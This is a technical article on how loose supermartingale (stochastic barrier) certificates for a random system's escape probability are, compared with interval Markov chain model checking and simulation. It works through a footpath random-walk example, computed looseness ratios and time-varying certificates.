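# How loose supermartingale bounds on escape probability are, compared with model checking and simulation

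## Escape probabilities and the certificates that bound them

A supermartingale certificate, which control engineers also call a stochastic barrier function, is a function that gives a proven upper limit on the probability that a random system ever enters a set of unsafe states. Researchers in control theory and formal verification build such certificates for drones, cars, heating systems and other machines whose behaviour is partly random. The exact probability cannot be computed for most of these machines, even some quite simple ones. The certificate's limit is never below the true probability but may be far above it, so anyone deciding whether a machine is safe enough needs to know how large the gap is and what causes it.

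### A random system and its escape probability

At each discrete time step, a system's state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed, becomes x′ = f(x, w), where f is a fixed function and w is noise drawn independently at each step.

A person walks in the dark along a footpath two metres wide, with a ditch on either side. Only the walker's distance x from the centre line matters, measured in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. Each step shifts the walker sideways by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the walker cannot see well enough to correct the drift. The safe set is the path itself, from −1 to 1, and the unsafe set is everything beyond it. The walker starts near the middle, so the initial set runs from −0.25 to 0.25. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the safety claim must hold, say ten.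 Apart from the footpath, this is the one-dimensional test system on which *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares several methods.

The escape probability is the probability that the walker lands in the ditch within the horizon. It depends on the starting point, and the convention is to use the worst start in the initial set, which for the walker is 25 centimetres off centre. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the true probability of staying on the path for ten steps as 0.9884, so the escape probability is 0.0116.

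### The conditions on a certificate

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money in a casino is the usual picture: it can go up on any one bet, but on average each bet leaves it the same or lower. A certificate attaches a quantity of this kind to a system. It assigns to every state x a number B(x), a sort of danger score, which is high in the unsafe set and tends not to rise as the system moves. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, set out the conditions in their common form (with a different letter for η):

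1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
3. B(x) ≤ η for every state in the initial set.
4. E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + β for every safe state, where E is the average over the noise in the next step.

The number η is the certificate's initial value, and β ≥ 0 is its slack per step. If β is zero, the score is a supermartingale for as long as the system stays safe. If β is positive, the score's expected value may rise by up to β per step, and the score is called a c-martingale. The fourth condition applies only to safe states, because nothing that happens after an escape can undo it.

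For the walker, the squared distance B(x) = x² works as a certificate. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in the ditch, and it is at most 0.25² = 0.0625 on the initial set, so η = 0.0625. Because the noise averages to zero, the expected value after one step is E[(x + w)²] = x² + E[w²] = x² + 0.1², so β = 0.01 everywhere on the path.

### Why the escape probability is at most η + Hβ

V_k(x) is the probability that the system, starting from x, enters the unsafe set within the next k steps. We can prove by induction on k that V_k(x) ≤ B(x) + kβ for every state x and every k.

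- With no steps left, V_0(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Conditions 1 and 2 put B(x) at or above that in both cases.
- Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. If x is unsafe, V_k(x) is 1, and B(x) alone is already at least 1. If x is safe, the system takes one step and then has k − 1 left, so V_k(x) = E[V_{k−1}(x′)]. By assumption this is at most E[B(x′)] + (k − 1)β, and by condition 4 that is at most B(x) + β + (k − 1)β, which is B(x) + kβ.

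Setting k = H and B to its largest value on the initial set gives the bound η + Hβ. For the walker, the certified bound is 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625.

The recursion for V_k in this proof is exact. Chen, Li and Yin (2025) stress in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* that one could in principle calculate the escape probability by working backwards through the recursion, and that a certificate is a function that stays above the true value at every stage. The exact calculation is impossible in most cases because every step requires an average at each of infinitely many states.

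The bound η + Hβ goes back at least to Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), who obtained it in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* by relaxing the supermartingale condition. It is the α = 1 case of a family of bounds in Xue (2024), *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, which lets the expected next value of B be as high as B(x)/α + β.

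Nobody has to find a certificate by hand. Software can search a class of functions for the one with the smallest η + Hβ, and Laurenti and Lahijanian ran such a search for the walker's system over polynomials of increasing degree. At degree 12 the certified escape probability was 0.1614, and at degree 16 it was still 0.1614, hardly better than the 0.1625 that x² gives on paper. (Their search at degree 2 returned an almost worthless 0.999. Since x² has degree 2 and meets all four conditions, that failure lies in the search and not in the conditions.)

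### Horizons with and without an end

The slack is added to the bound at every step, so any certificate with positive slack eventually becomes uninformative. The same function gives a bound of 0.2625 for twenty steps, but from 94 steps onwards the bound is above 1 and gives no information about the probability.

If β is zero, the bound is η for every finite horizon. It also holds for an infinite horizon, because the probability of escape within H steps never exceeds η and converges to the probability of ever escaping as H grows. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, trace stochastic barrier functions to Ville's inequality, which gives the infinite-horizon bound directly. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) states the inequality as follows: for a non-negative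 supermartingale X_0, X_1, X_2, … and any c > 0, the probability that the sequence ever reaches c is at most E[X_0]/c.

Markov's inequality limits the probability that the gambler holds at least c at any single moment, and Ville's inequality gives the same limit on the probability that she ever does. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) proves this with a stopping argument of the following kind. Suppose the gambler leaves the table as soon as she holds c. Stopping cannot raise her average, so on average she ends with no more than she brought. She has at least c whenever she stops, so c times the probability of stopping is at most her starting money. With c = 1 and the danger score in place of the money, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most η. The same argument gives the finite-horizon bound, because the quantity B(x_k) + (H − k)β starts at no more than η + Hβ and its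 expected value does not rise while the system is safe.

According to Chen and colleagues, infinite-horizon certificates came first, and finite-horizon ones followed because most practical systems cannot meet the stricter requirement. The walker is an example. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so from every point on the path, the chance of leaving it in the next step is at least some fixed positive number. Given unlimited steps, the walker ends in the ditch with probability one. Cao and colleagues note that the same holds for any bounded safe set under this type of noise. A certificate with zero slack still exists, such as the constant function B = 1, but its initial value is 1, so the bound it gives is also 1.

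An infinite-horizon bound is informative only if the risk of escape dies away over time. This happens if the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside, or if the noise shrinks as the system settles. One of the test systems of Chen and colleagues is of the second kind. The state starts at −0.9, the safe set is again −1 to 1, and each step multiplies the state by −0.5 + w, with w uniform between −1 and 1. The expected fourth power of that multiplier is 0.7625, so B(x) = x⁴ falls on average at every step and needs no slack. Its starting value, 0.9⁴ or 0.656, bounds the probability that the system ever escapes. Chen and colleagues computed the probability of escape within 50 steps exhaustively and got 0.2321. Extending the horizon to infinity leaves that figure unchanged to far more digits than they print, because the state is nearly zero by step 50.

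### What the bound is good for

The four conditions do not involve time. Checking a certificate requires looking only one step ahead from each safe state, and the proof extends this check to the whole horizon. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolbox for building certificates, identifies this as the key advantage over other verification methods, since static constraints replace tracking the system's growing uncertainty from step to step. The other methods have to track it in some form. Simulation follows sampled runs from one starting state at a time and produces an estimate instead of a proof. An interval Markov chain, a finite model whose transition probabilities lie in known intervals, needs a number of cells that grows exponentially with the dimension of the system.

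The bound of 0.1625 holds for every starting point between −0.25 and 0.25. The proof also gives a separate bound for each starting point x, B(x) + Hβ, which is 0.10 for a walker who starts on the centre line. A reader can verify that the function satisfies the four inequalities without trusting the search that found it.

A low certified bound shows that the system is safe to that degree, but a high one does not show that the system is dangerous, because the true escape probability could be anywhere between zero and the bound.

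### The looseness ratio

The looseness ratio measures the gap by dividing the certified bound by a reference value for the same escape probability. The reference value may come from exact calculation, a fine finite model or simulation. A ratio of 1 means the bound is exact. For the degree-16 polynomial certificate on the walker's system, the ratio is 0.1614 / 0.0116, or about 14. For x⁴ on the system with the shrinking noise, it is 0.656 / 0.2321, or about 2.8.

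The looseness ratio has to compare escape probabilities, because probabilities of staying safe can hide how loose a bound is. Laurenti and Lahijanian report a certified safety probability of 0.8386 against a true value of 0.9884, so the certified value is about 85 per cent of the true one. Over a thousand runs, however, the certificate allows up to 161 expected escapes, while the true expected number is about 12. The distortion is worse for safer systems. If certified safety is 0.99 and true safety is 0.999999, the two differ by only about one percentage point, but the looseness ratio is 10,000.

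Papers in this field mostly report safety probabilities, so calculating the ratios means subtracting them from 1, which magnifies rounding error. Rounded to two decimals, the walker's safety figures are 0.84 and 0.99, so the escape probabilities become 0.16 and 0.01 and their ratio becomes 16 instead of 14. The error can be larger, because a printed safety of 0.99 stands for any escape probability between 0.005 and 0.015, a threefold range. The *StochasticBarrier.jl* paper reports that its toolbox improves some safety bounds from 0 to 1.0, and a printed 1.0 gives no usable ratio. Unlike most, Chen and colleagues print the unsafe probability itself, to four decimals.

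A fair ratio also needs a reference value for the same horizon and starting states as the bound. A walker who starts on the centre line escapes within ten steps with a probability of only about 0.002. Dividing the bound for the whole initial set by that figure would give a ratio of around 80, mostly because it compares the worst start with the best.

A probability bound above 1 is meaningless, so the largest meaningful ratio is 1 divided by the reference value, which is about 86 for the walker and only 4.3 for the system with shrinking noise. The second system's ratio of 2.8 is therefore closer to its maximum than the walker's 14, so the ratio is best read together with the certified bound.

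## Reference values from model checking and simulation

The looseness ratio is the certificate's bound divided by the reference value, so a reference that is twice the true escape probability makes the certificate look twice as tight as it is. Calculation on a finite model of the system can enclose the true value between two proven limits, but the computation required grows very fast with the number of state variables. Simulation works for almost any system, but it works poorly when escapes are rare.

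### Finite chains

If a system has finitely many states, its escape probability can be found by solving a set of linear equations. Suppose the footpath is three flagstones long, with the ditch beyond the left stone and a gate beyond the right one, and each step takes the walker one stone to the left or right with equal probability. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of ending in the ditch from the left, middle and right stones. A step from the left stone is equally likely to end in the ditch or on the middle stone, so p₁ = ½ + ½p₂. Similarly, p₂ = ½p₁ + ½p₃, and p₃ = ½p₂ because a walker who goes through the gate can no longer end in the ditch. The solution is p₁ = ¾, p₂ = ½ and p₃ = ¼.

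A finite horizon doesn't require solving the equations. The calculation starts from zero for every stone and applies the three right-hand sides once per step. The values are ½, 0 and 0 after one step and ½, ¼ and 0 after two. With more steps they rise towards ¾, ½ and ¼. This is the recursion for V_k from the proof of the certified bound, and it is easy to compute here because each average runs over two neighbours.

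Probabilistic model checkers, such as the widely used programs PRISM and Storm, do such calculations on large chains. For a finite horizon, their only numerical error is rounding. For an infinite horizon, a common method is to repeat the recursion until the values barely change, but in a slow-moving chain this can happen while they are still far from their limit. A second sequence that starts from 1 and descends guards against this, since the true value lies between the two sequences.

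### Cutting a continuous system into cells

The walker's position can be any number between −1 and 1, so no finite chain describes it exactly. The standard method divides the safe set into cells, treats each cell as one state of a finite model and adds one more state for the ditch. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe this method alongside certificates.

A cell has no single transition probability, because the probability depends on where in the cell the walker stands. With cells 10 centimetres wide, a walker 20 centimetres to the right of centre has a probability of 0.136 of ending its next step between 30 and 40 centimetres. For a walker at 30 centimetres, the other end of the same cell, the probability is 0.341. The finite model therefore stores the interval from 0.136 to 0.341. An interval Markov chain is the full table of such intervals, one for each pair of cells. Many papers use interval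 Markov decision processes (IMDPs), which also include a choice of control input. Without inputs, these reduce to interval Markov chains, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes.

Value iteration then works backwards from the horizon, as on the flagstones, but it has to run twice. One run produces an upper limit on the escape probability. It starts with the value 1 for the ditch and 0 for every cell of the path. In each round, it computes a new value for each cell from the worst distribution that the intervals allow. Finding that distribution is a linear programme with a simple solution. Every destination first receives the lower end of its interval. The remaining probability goes to the destination with the highest value until that one reaches the upper end of its interval, then to the next highest, and so on until none is left. The cell's new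 value is the average of the destinations' values under this distribution. After H rounds, no point in a cell has an escape probability above the cell's value.

The other run fills up the least dangerous destinations first and yields a lower limit on the escape probability, which a certificate does not provide. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm both implement this kind of calculation, called robust value iteration.

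The distance between the limits depends on the width of the cells. In every round, the upper run in effect moves the walker to the edge of the cell nearer the ditch. With 10-centimetre cells, someone who lands 31 centimetres off centre counts as being at 40. This outward rounding adds about 5 centimetres per step on average, or half a metre over ten steps, and the path extends only a metre on each side of the centre. With 2-centimetre cells, the rounding adds about 10 centimetres over ten steps.

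A simpler method picks one representative point in each cell and uses the transition probabilities from that point, which gives an ordinary Markov chain. The answer is approximate, so a separate calculation has to bound its error. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that this error bound generally grows in proportion to the number of steps, as the slack term Hβ does in a certificate, and is usually more conservative than the bounds from an interval chain.

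### Finer grids and their cost

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the upper limit from the interval model converges to the true escape probability as the grid becomes finer. Their theorem assumes that the safe set is a bounded box, that the grid is uniform, and that the probability of landing in any given set changes by at most L per unit change in the starting point. Each step adds at most Lδ to the error, where δ is the cell width, so the error after H steps is at most HLδ. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε with this bound requires cells no wider than ε/(HL), and a box with sides of length l in n dimensions contains about (lHL/ε)ⁿ such cells.

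For the walker, L is about 4 per metre, the peak of the normal density for a step. With 2-centimetre cells, the theorem bounds the error by 10 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.8, which is too large to be useful for a probability. The actual error is 0.0134, about a sixtieth of that. Guaranteeing an error of 0.001 with this formula would take 80,000 cells, or 6.4 billion if the walker moved in two dimensions. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the rate as conservative and recommend judging a grid by the distance between its computed upper and lower limits.

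No such shortcut removes the exponent n. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 100 cells for a system with one state variable and 100 million for a system with four. The table of intervals is even larger because it has an entry for every pair of cells, so memory usually runs out before time does.

If the noise in each state variable is independent of the others, the model can save memory by storing the intervals for each axis separately. On a grid of four columns and five rows, that means nine intervals per starting cell instead of the twenty in an ordinary table. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) applies this to a linear system with seven state variables and eight cells per axis, about 2.1 million cells in all. Storing the intervals took 2.3 gigabytes, compared with about 70 terabytes for an ordinary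 table, and value iteration took just under four hours.

The resulting certified safety over ten steps was 0.952 on average, with an average gap of 0.048 between the lower and upper limits. The upper limit on safety is therefore practically 1, and the escape probability lies between 0 and about 0.05. If a certificate for the same system gave a bound of 0.5, this reference would show that the bound was at least ten times too high, but it could not set a maximum on that factor, because the range for the escape probability includes zero.

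On a model of a heated building with four state variables, the same method gave an average lower limit on safety of 0.263, compared with 0.090 and 0.174 from two tools that use ordinary interval tables. The upper and lower limits were still 0.73 apart, so the result is almost useless as a reference value. The grid had only 1,225 cells, about six per axis.

Mathiesen and colleagues also tracked the error on a car-parking problem with two state variables. They computed a reach-avoid probability, the probability of reaching a target without first entering a forbidden region. The average distance between the limits after 100 steps was 0.0204 with 50 cells per axis and 0.0014 with 600. Making the cells twelve times narrower reduced the error about fifteenfold, roughly in proportion to their width, but raised memory use from 36 megabytes to 59 gigabytes. The error rose a little at some grid sizes,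 which Mathiesen and colleagues attribute to grid lines that did not line up with the edges of the target and the forbidden region. With 50 cells per axis, SySCoRe, a tool that builds models with single transition probabilities, had an error of 0.265 but needed less than one megabyte.

### What simulation can establish

Each simulation run starts from a given state, draws the noise for H steps and records whether the system escaped. If the system escapes in k of n runs, the estimate of the escape probability is k/n. If the true probability is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains p in about 95 per cent of such experiments. For the walker who starts 25 centimetres off centre, 10,000 runs would produce about 116 escapes and an interval of roughly 0.0116 ± 0.0021.

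The relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of escapes. Estimating a small probability to within 10 per cent takes about 384 escapes, whatever the probability is. That requires some 33,000 runs for the walker and 384 million for a system that escapes once in a million runs. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables, although each run takes longer when there are more of them. Simulation is therefore often the only available reference for large systems.

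When no run escapes, the standard error formula gives zero, however few runs there were. An upper bound on the escape probability p can instead be found by asking how large p could be while n clean runs remained plausible. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. A thousand clean runs thus support an escape probability of at most 0.003 at 95 per cent confidence, and a claim of at most one in a million needs about three million clean runs. A system whose escape probability was exactly 3/n would still complete n runs without an escape about one time in twenty, whereas a certificate that satisfies its four conditions has no such failure rate.

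If no simulated run escapes, simulation gives only a lower limit on how loose a bound is. For example, if none of a thousand runs escapes, the escape probability is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. If a certificate gives a bound of 0.05, the looseness ratio is then at least 0.05/0.003, or about 17, at the same confidence. The true ratio could be far higher, and a more precise estimate needs enough runs to see escapes.

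Simulating from randomly drawn starting points can underestimate the escape probability, because it estimates the average over the initial set, while the escape probability is defined at the set's worst point. By a rough calculation, the walker's average over uniformly drawn starts is between 0.004 and 0.005, less than half the worst-case value of 0.0116. Measured against this average, the best polynomial certificate would seem about 35 times too loose instead of 14. Simulating from the worst point avoids this but requires knowing where that point is. For the walker, it is plainly one of the two ends of the initial set. With six state variables and a cube-shaped initial set, the worst point may well be a corner, and only about one random start in a million lies within a tenth of the range from that corner on all six axes.

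Spreading the runs over many starting points does not help much either. A thousand runs without an escape from each of a hundred points support a limit of 0.003 for each point individually, but they guarantee nothing about the points in between. An interval chain's bounds hold for every point in a cell because its transition probability intervals are valid for all of them.

### Ten estimates for one walker

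Laurenti and Lahijanian applied both kinds of method to the walker's system with the same safe set, initial set and horizon as before. They report safety probabilities. The table converts them to escape probabilities and divides each by the true value.

| Method | Safety probability | Escape probability | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS certificate, degree 2 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 86 |
| SOS certificate, degree 4 | 0.8275 | 0.1725 | 14.9 |
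| SOS certificate, degree 8 | 0.8379 | 0.1621 | 14.0 |
| SOS certificate, degree 12 | 0.8386 | 0.1614 | 13.9 |
| SOS certificate, degree 16 | 0.8386 | 0.1614 | 13.9 |
| Neural network certificate | 0.802 | 0.198 | 17.1 |
| Indicator function as certificate | 0 | 1 | 86 |
| Interval chain, cells of 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.249 | 21.5 |
| Interval chain, cells of 0.02 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 2.2 |
| True value | 0.9884 | 0.0116 | 1 |

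Sum of squares (SOS) is the technique that turns the search for a polynomial certificate into a problem a convex solver can handle. The neural network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The indicator function is 1 in the ditch and 0 on the path, so its initial value is 0. But a walker at the edge of the path has an even chance of stepping off, so the slack is 0.5 per step and the bound after ten steps is 5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The degree-12 and degree-16 polynomials have the same value mostly because of a limit in the inequality itself.

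The ratio column depends on the true value, and Laurenti and Lahijanian do not state how they obtained it. If they simulated it, they would have needed about 18 million runs to settle the fourth decimal at 95 per cent confidence. The value can be checked roughly by hand. After ten steps the walker's total displacement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10, or 0.316 metres. From 25 centimetres off centre, the probability of being beyond the nearer edge at step ten is 0.0089, so the escape probability is at least that. If walkers who crossed this edge kept walking, their remaining steps would be as likely to take them outwards as back, so at least half of them would still be beyond it at step ten. The probability of ever crossing it is therefore at most twice 0.0089, and the far edge adds less than 0.0001. The true value lies between 0.0089 and 0.018, which is consistent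 with the reported 0.0116, and the looseness ratio of the best polynomial is between 9 and 18.

The coarse interval chain does worse than every polynomial from degree 4 upwards, and worse than the neural network. Its 20 cells are each as wide as the standard deviation of a step, and the outward rounding costs more than the certificates lose through their slack. A smaller part of the loss comes from the position of the grid lines. They fall at multiples of 10 centimetres, so the cell that contains the starting point at 25 centimetres extends to 30, and its value has to cover that more dangerous start as well. (The caption of a figure in the same paper gives 0.756 for the coarse grid where the table has 0.751. The ratio is about 21 either way.)

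With the coarse grid as the reference, the degree-16 polynomial has a looseness ratio of 0.1614/0.249, or 0.65. A valid certified bound cannot be lower than the true probability, so a ratio below 1 shows that the reference is too high. With the fine grid's upper limit of 0.025 as the reference, the ratio is 6.5, which is less than half the true factor, but the error is harder to notice because the ratio is above 1. The remedy is to check the lower limit too, or to refine the grid until the answer stops changing. Extrapolating from the two grids in the table, a grid of about a thousand cells would probably bring the walker's upper limit to within 10 per cent of the true value. This is a trivial calculation for one state variable, but the same resolution for three would need a billion cells.

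### Tighter finite models

Part of the looseness of an interval chain comes from treating its intervals separately. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example where the system's noise is uniform between −1 and 1. It cuts the noise into five equal pieces, each with probability 1/5, and computes the set of states the system can reach from a given cell under each piece. The first piece always leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. None of these sets fits inside one cell, so the lower end of every interval is zero. The upper end is 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the four cells between them.

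Suppose the danger rises from cell 1 to cell 6. The worst distribution that the intervals allow puts 1/5 on cell 6 and 2/5 each on cells 5 and 4. The real system cannot produce this distribution, because the first piece of noise always leads to cell 1 or 2. Gracia and Lahijanian therefore use a set-valued model, which assigns probability 1/5 to each pair of neighbouring cells and leaves open only which cell of the pair the system lands in. The worst case then spreads the probability evenly over cells 2 to 6. If the danger equals the cell number, the average danger in the worst case falls from 4.8 to 4. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued model is never looser than the interval model on the same grid.

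On a temperature-control system for four rooms, with a fixed controller, a horizon of 15 steps and about 20,700 cells, the set-valued model reduced the average distance between the lower and upper limits from the interval model's 0.150 to 0.021. Averaged over 100 randomly chosen starting cells, the upper limit on the escape probability fell from 0.143 to 0.025. The set-valued model used 0.54 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.20, and value iteration took 6.8 minutes instead of 1.1. Simulation from the same 100 cells, with 1,000 runs each, gave a safety probability of 1.000 to three decimals, which means at most about 50 escapes in 100,000 runs. Even the improved upper limit is therefore at least about 50 times the simulated frequency, and a certificate compared with it might look much tighter than it is.

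A finer grid is guaranteed to close the remaining gap only for some types of model. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, prove that the limits converge to the true probability if the set of distributions that the model allows for each cell shrinks to a single distribution as the grid becomes finer. Set-valued models have this property, but interval models built from reachable sets, as in the five-piece example, do not always have it. In that example, when every reachable set straddles a border, the lower end of every interval stays at zero even with narrower cells. The convergence theorem of Laurenti and Lahijanian avoids this problem by assuming the exact smallest and largest transition probabilities over each cell, which are available for simple cases such as the walker's, where normally distributed noise is added to the state.

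Refinement can even make a limit worse. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example from another class of models, in which two timers race. The first runs out at a random time between 3 and 4, the second at a random time between 0 and 4. The true probability that the first runs out before the second is 1/8. Splitting the second timer's range at 2 gives an upper limit of 1/2. Splitting it at 1 and 3 gives more and mostly narrower intervals, but the limit rises to 3/4, because the middle interval, from 1 to 3, touches the first timer's range and so times between 1 and 2 are no longer ruled out.

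All these constructions need the system's equations. *DARSY* (2026) describes a tool that builds an interval model from a simulator alone. For each cell and control input, the tool draws two independent batches of samples. It uses a small first batch to find which neighbouring cells the system tends to reach, and the second to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, for the probability of reaching each of them. The rule of 3/n is the special case of this interval's upper limit for a count of zero. The tool counts any transition to a cell outside the selected neighbours as a failure, which can only make the result more cautious.

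All the intervals must hold at once, so each needs a higher confidence than the whole. With 10,000 intervals and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each may fail with a probability of only 0.000005. If none of n samples reaches a cell, the upper limit on the probability of reaching it is then about 12/n instead of 3/n. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the number of intervals by estimating each state variable separately, assuming that the variables' next values are independent given the present state. A reference value from such a model is statistical, like one from simulation, but it covers every starting point in a cell.

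## The loss built into the supermartingale condition

On the footpath, polynomials of degree 12 and degree 16 certify the same bound on the escape probability, 0.1614, which is about 14 times the true value. Whether another kind of function could do much better depends on the slack in the supermartingale condition. With zero slack and no time limit, the best certificate gives the exact escape probability, but with a constant slack at every step, no function brings the walker's bound below about 0.13, which is 11 times the true value. Except where a paper is named, these figures come from elementary calculations, not a published source.

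### Zero slack: the smallest certificate is exact

Let V(x) be the probability that a system starting from x ever enters the unsafe set. V is itself a certificate because it is never negative, equals 1 on the unsafe set, and meets the supermartingale condition with zero slack. From a safe state, the chance of ever escaping equals the average chance one step later, so E[V(x′)] = V(x). The largest value of V on the initial set is the escape probability, so the bound is exact.

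The induction that proves the certified bound also shows that every zero-slack certificate is at least the escape probability V at every state. V is itself such a certificate, so it is the smallest one. If an infinite-horizon bound is loose, the cause is the choice of function or the search that found it, not the supermartingale condition.

A walk on a sloping path shows how much the choice matters. The walker starts d stones from a ditch and has unlimited path on the other side. Each step takes her one stone towards the ditch with probability 0.3 and one stone away with probability 0.7. The escape probability V(d), the chance that she ever reaches the ditch, satisfies V(d) = 0.3V(d − 1) + 0.7V(d + 1), where V(0) = 1 and V(d) tends to zero as d grows. Trying V(d) = rᵈ gives 0.7r² − r + 0.3 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 3/7. Only 3/7 makes V tend to zero, so the exact escape probability is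 (3/7)ᵈ.

The function rᵈ is a valid certificate whenever 0.3 + 0.7r² ≤ r, which holds for every r from 3/7 to 1. Suppose a search returns r = ½. From five stones away, the certified bound is 0.031 and the true probability is 0.0145, so the bound is 2.2 times too high. From twenty stones away, the bound is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the true probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁸, a ratio of 22. From d stones away the ratio is (7/6)ᵈ, so the same small error in r loosens the bound more as the escape becomes rarer. To keep the ratio below 2 at twenty stones, r would have to be below 0.444, within 4 per cent of the best value, 3/7.

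### Constant slack: a limit that no function can pass

For a finite horizon, the bound η + Hβ uses one function and one slack β for all H steps. Laurenti and Lahijanian give two reasons why it is loose. The function lies above the indicator function of the unsafe set, and β is the function's largest expected rise anywhere in the safe set, which the bound adds at every step even if the system rarely visits the states where that rise occurs. They conclude that bounds from certificates of this kind, unlike those from grids, are not guaranteed to converge to the true probability.

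For the walker, x² gives a bound of 0.1625. A function that ignores small deviations does slightly better. Let the score be zero within a distance a of the centre line and grow with the square of the distance beyond that:

B(x) = (max(|x| − a, 0))² / (1 − a)².

The numerator is the squared distance from x to the nearest point p of the strip from −a to a. After one step, the walker is no further from the strip than she is from p, and her expected squared distance from p is (x − p)² + σ², where σ = 0.1 is the standard deviation of a step. The slack is therefore at most σ²/(1 − a)². For the worst start, 0.25, the bound is

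[(0.25 − a)² + Hσ²] / (1 − a)².

The bound is smallest at a ≈ 0.117. Its value there is Hσ²/(d² + Hσ²) = 0.1/0.6625 = 0.151, where d = 0.75 is the distance from the start to the nearer edge. This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, for the probability that a quantity with variance Hσ² exceeds its mean by d or more. The bound is 13 times the true escape probability of 0.0116 and only a little below the bound from the best polynomial.

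For any certificate, the bound from a given start equals the escape probability plus three amounts: the average score that surviving runs still have at step H, the average by which the score exceeds 1 at the moment of escape, and the slack that the system did not use. For x² on the footpath, every safe state uses the full slack of 0.01, and the excess at escape is less than 0.002. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from walkers who are still on the path after ten steps, and they account for about 0.149 of the 0.1625 bound. They are typically about 39 centimetres off centre, with a score of about 0.15, which stays in the bound although their walk is over. With the indicator function, surviving walkers have a score of zero, but nearly all of the slack goes unused, because it must be 0.5 to cover the edge and states elsewhere need almost none. Every other function has some mixture of the two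 losses.

The sum η + 10β has a lower limit. Suppose a second walker may go home whenever she likes, provided that she takes no more than ten steps on average. However she decides when to stop, the score rises by at most β per step on average, so her expected score when she stops is at most η + 10β. Her score is at least 1 if she stops in the ditch. So for every certificate with a constant slack, η + 10β is at least her probability of stopping there.

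The second walker can take advantage of this freedom by going home early when things go well and using the saved steps when she is near the edge. If she starts 25 centimetres off centre and goes home as soon as she is within about 19 centimetres of the centre line, she takes ten steps on average and ends in the ditch about 13 per cent of the time. This estimate uses the known average distance by which a normally distributed step overshoots a line. No certificate with a constant slack can therefore prove a bound much below 0.13 for the first walker, who must stop after exactly ten steps. A duality argument from linear programming shows that the best certificates come arbitrarily close to the second walker's highest probability of ending in the ditch.

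The best polynomial's looseness ratio of 14 is therefore the product of about 11 from the constant slack and about 1.2 from the polynomial form and the search.

The first factor grows quickly as the system becomes safer, because Cantelli's bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the variance while the true probability shrinks exponentially. If the walker's steps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres instead of 10, the formula gives 0.025/0.5875 = 0.043. By the same reasoning about the last step as before, the true escape probability is between 1 and 2.1 in a million, so the looseness ratio is between 20,000 and 41,000. A better function would hardly help, since a walker who may go home early still ends in the ditch nearly 4 per cent of the time.

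### Functions that change with time

The induction behind the certified bound also works with a different function B_k for each number k of steps remaining. Each B_k must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and E[B_{k−1}(x′)] must be at most B_k(x) for every safe x. Then B_k(x) is at least the probability of escaping within k steps, and the bound is the largest value of B_H on the initial set.

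An exponential function suits normally distributed noise, because the average of exp(λ(x + w)) is exp(λx) times the constant exp(λ²σ²/2). For the right-hand ditch, take

B_k(x) = exp(λ(x − 1) + kλ²σ²/2).

With k steps left and a distance d to the edge, the function exp(−λd + kλ²σ²/2) is at least 1 beyond the edge, where d is negative, and its expected value doesn't change from one step to the next. For a start at distance d and a horizon of H steps, it gives the bound exp(−λd + Hλ²σ²/2). The best choice, λ = d/(Hσ²) = 7.5, gives exp(−d²/(2Hσ²)) = 0.060. A matching term for the left-hand ditch adds 0.0014, so the certified bound is 0.0615 and the looseness ratio is 5.3. When σ is 5 centimetres, the same formula gives 13 in a million, and the ratio stays between 6 and 13, whereas the constant slack gave ratios in the tens of thousands.

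Time enters here only by multiplying a single function of position by 1.32 for each step remaining, so a certificate that allows the expected score to rise in proportion to its current value achieves the same bound. Xue (2024) studied a family of conditions that includes this case.

The loss disappears if the functions may depend on time in any way. Setting B_k = V_k satisfies every condition with equality and gives the exact escape probability. Adding a clock to the state gives the same result. A walk of at most ten steps then becomes an infinite-horizon system that stops when the clock reaches ten, and its smallest zero-slack certificate is exact. But computing V_k requires the full dynamic programming that certificates are meant to avoid.

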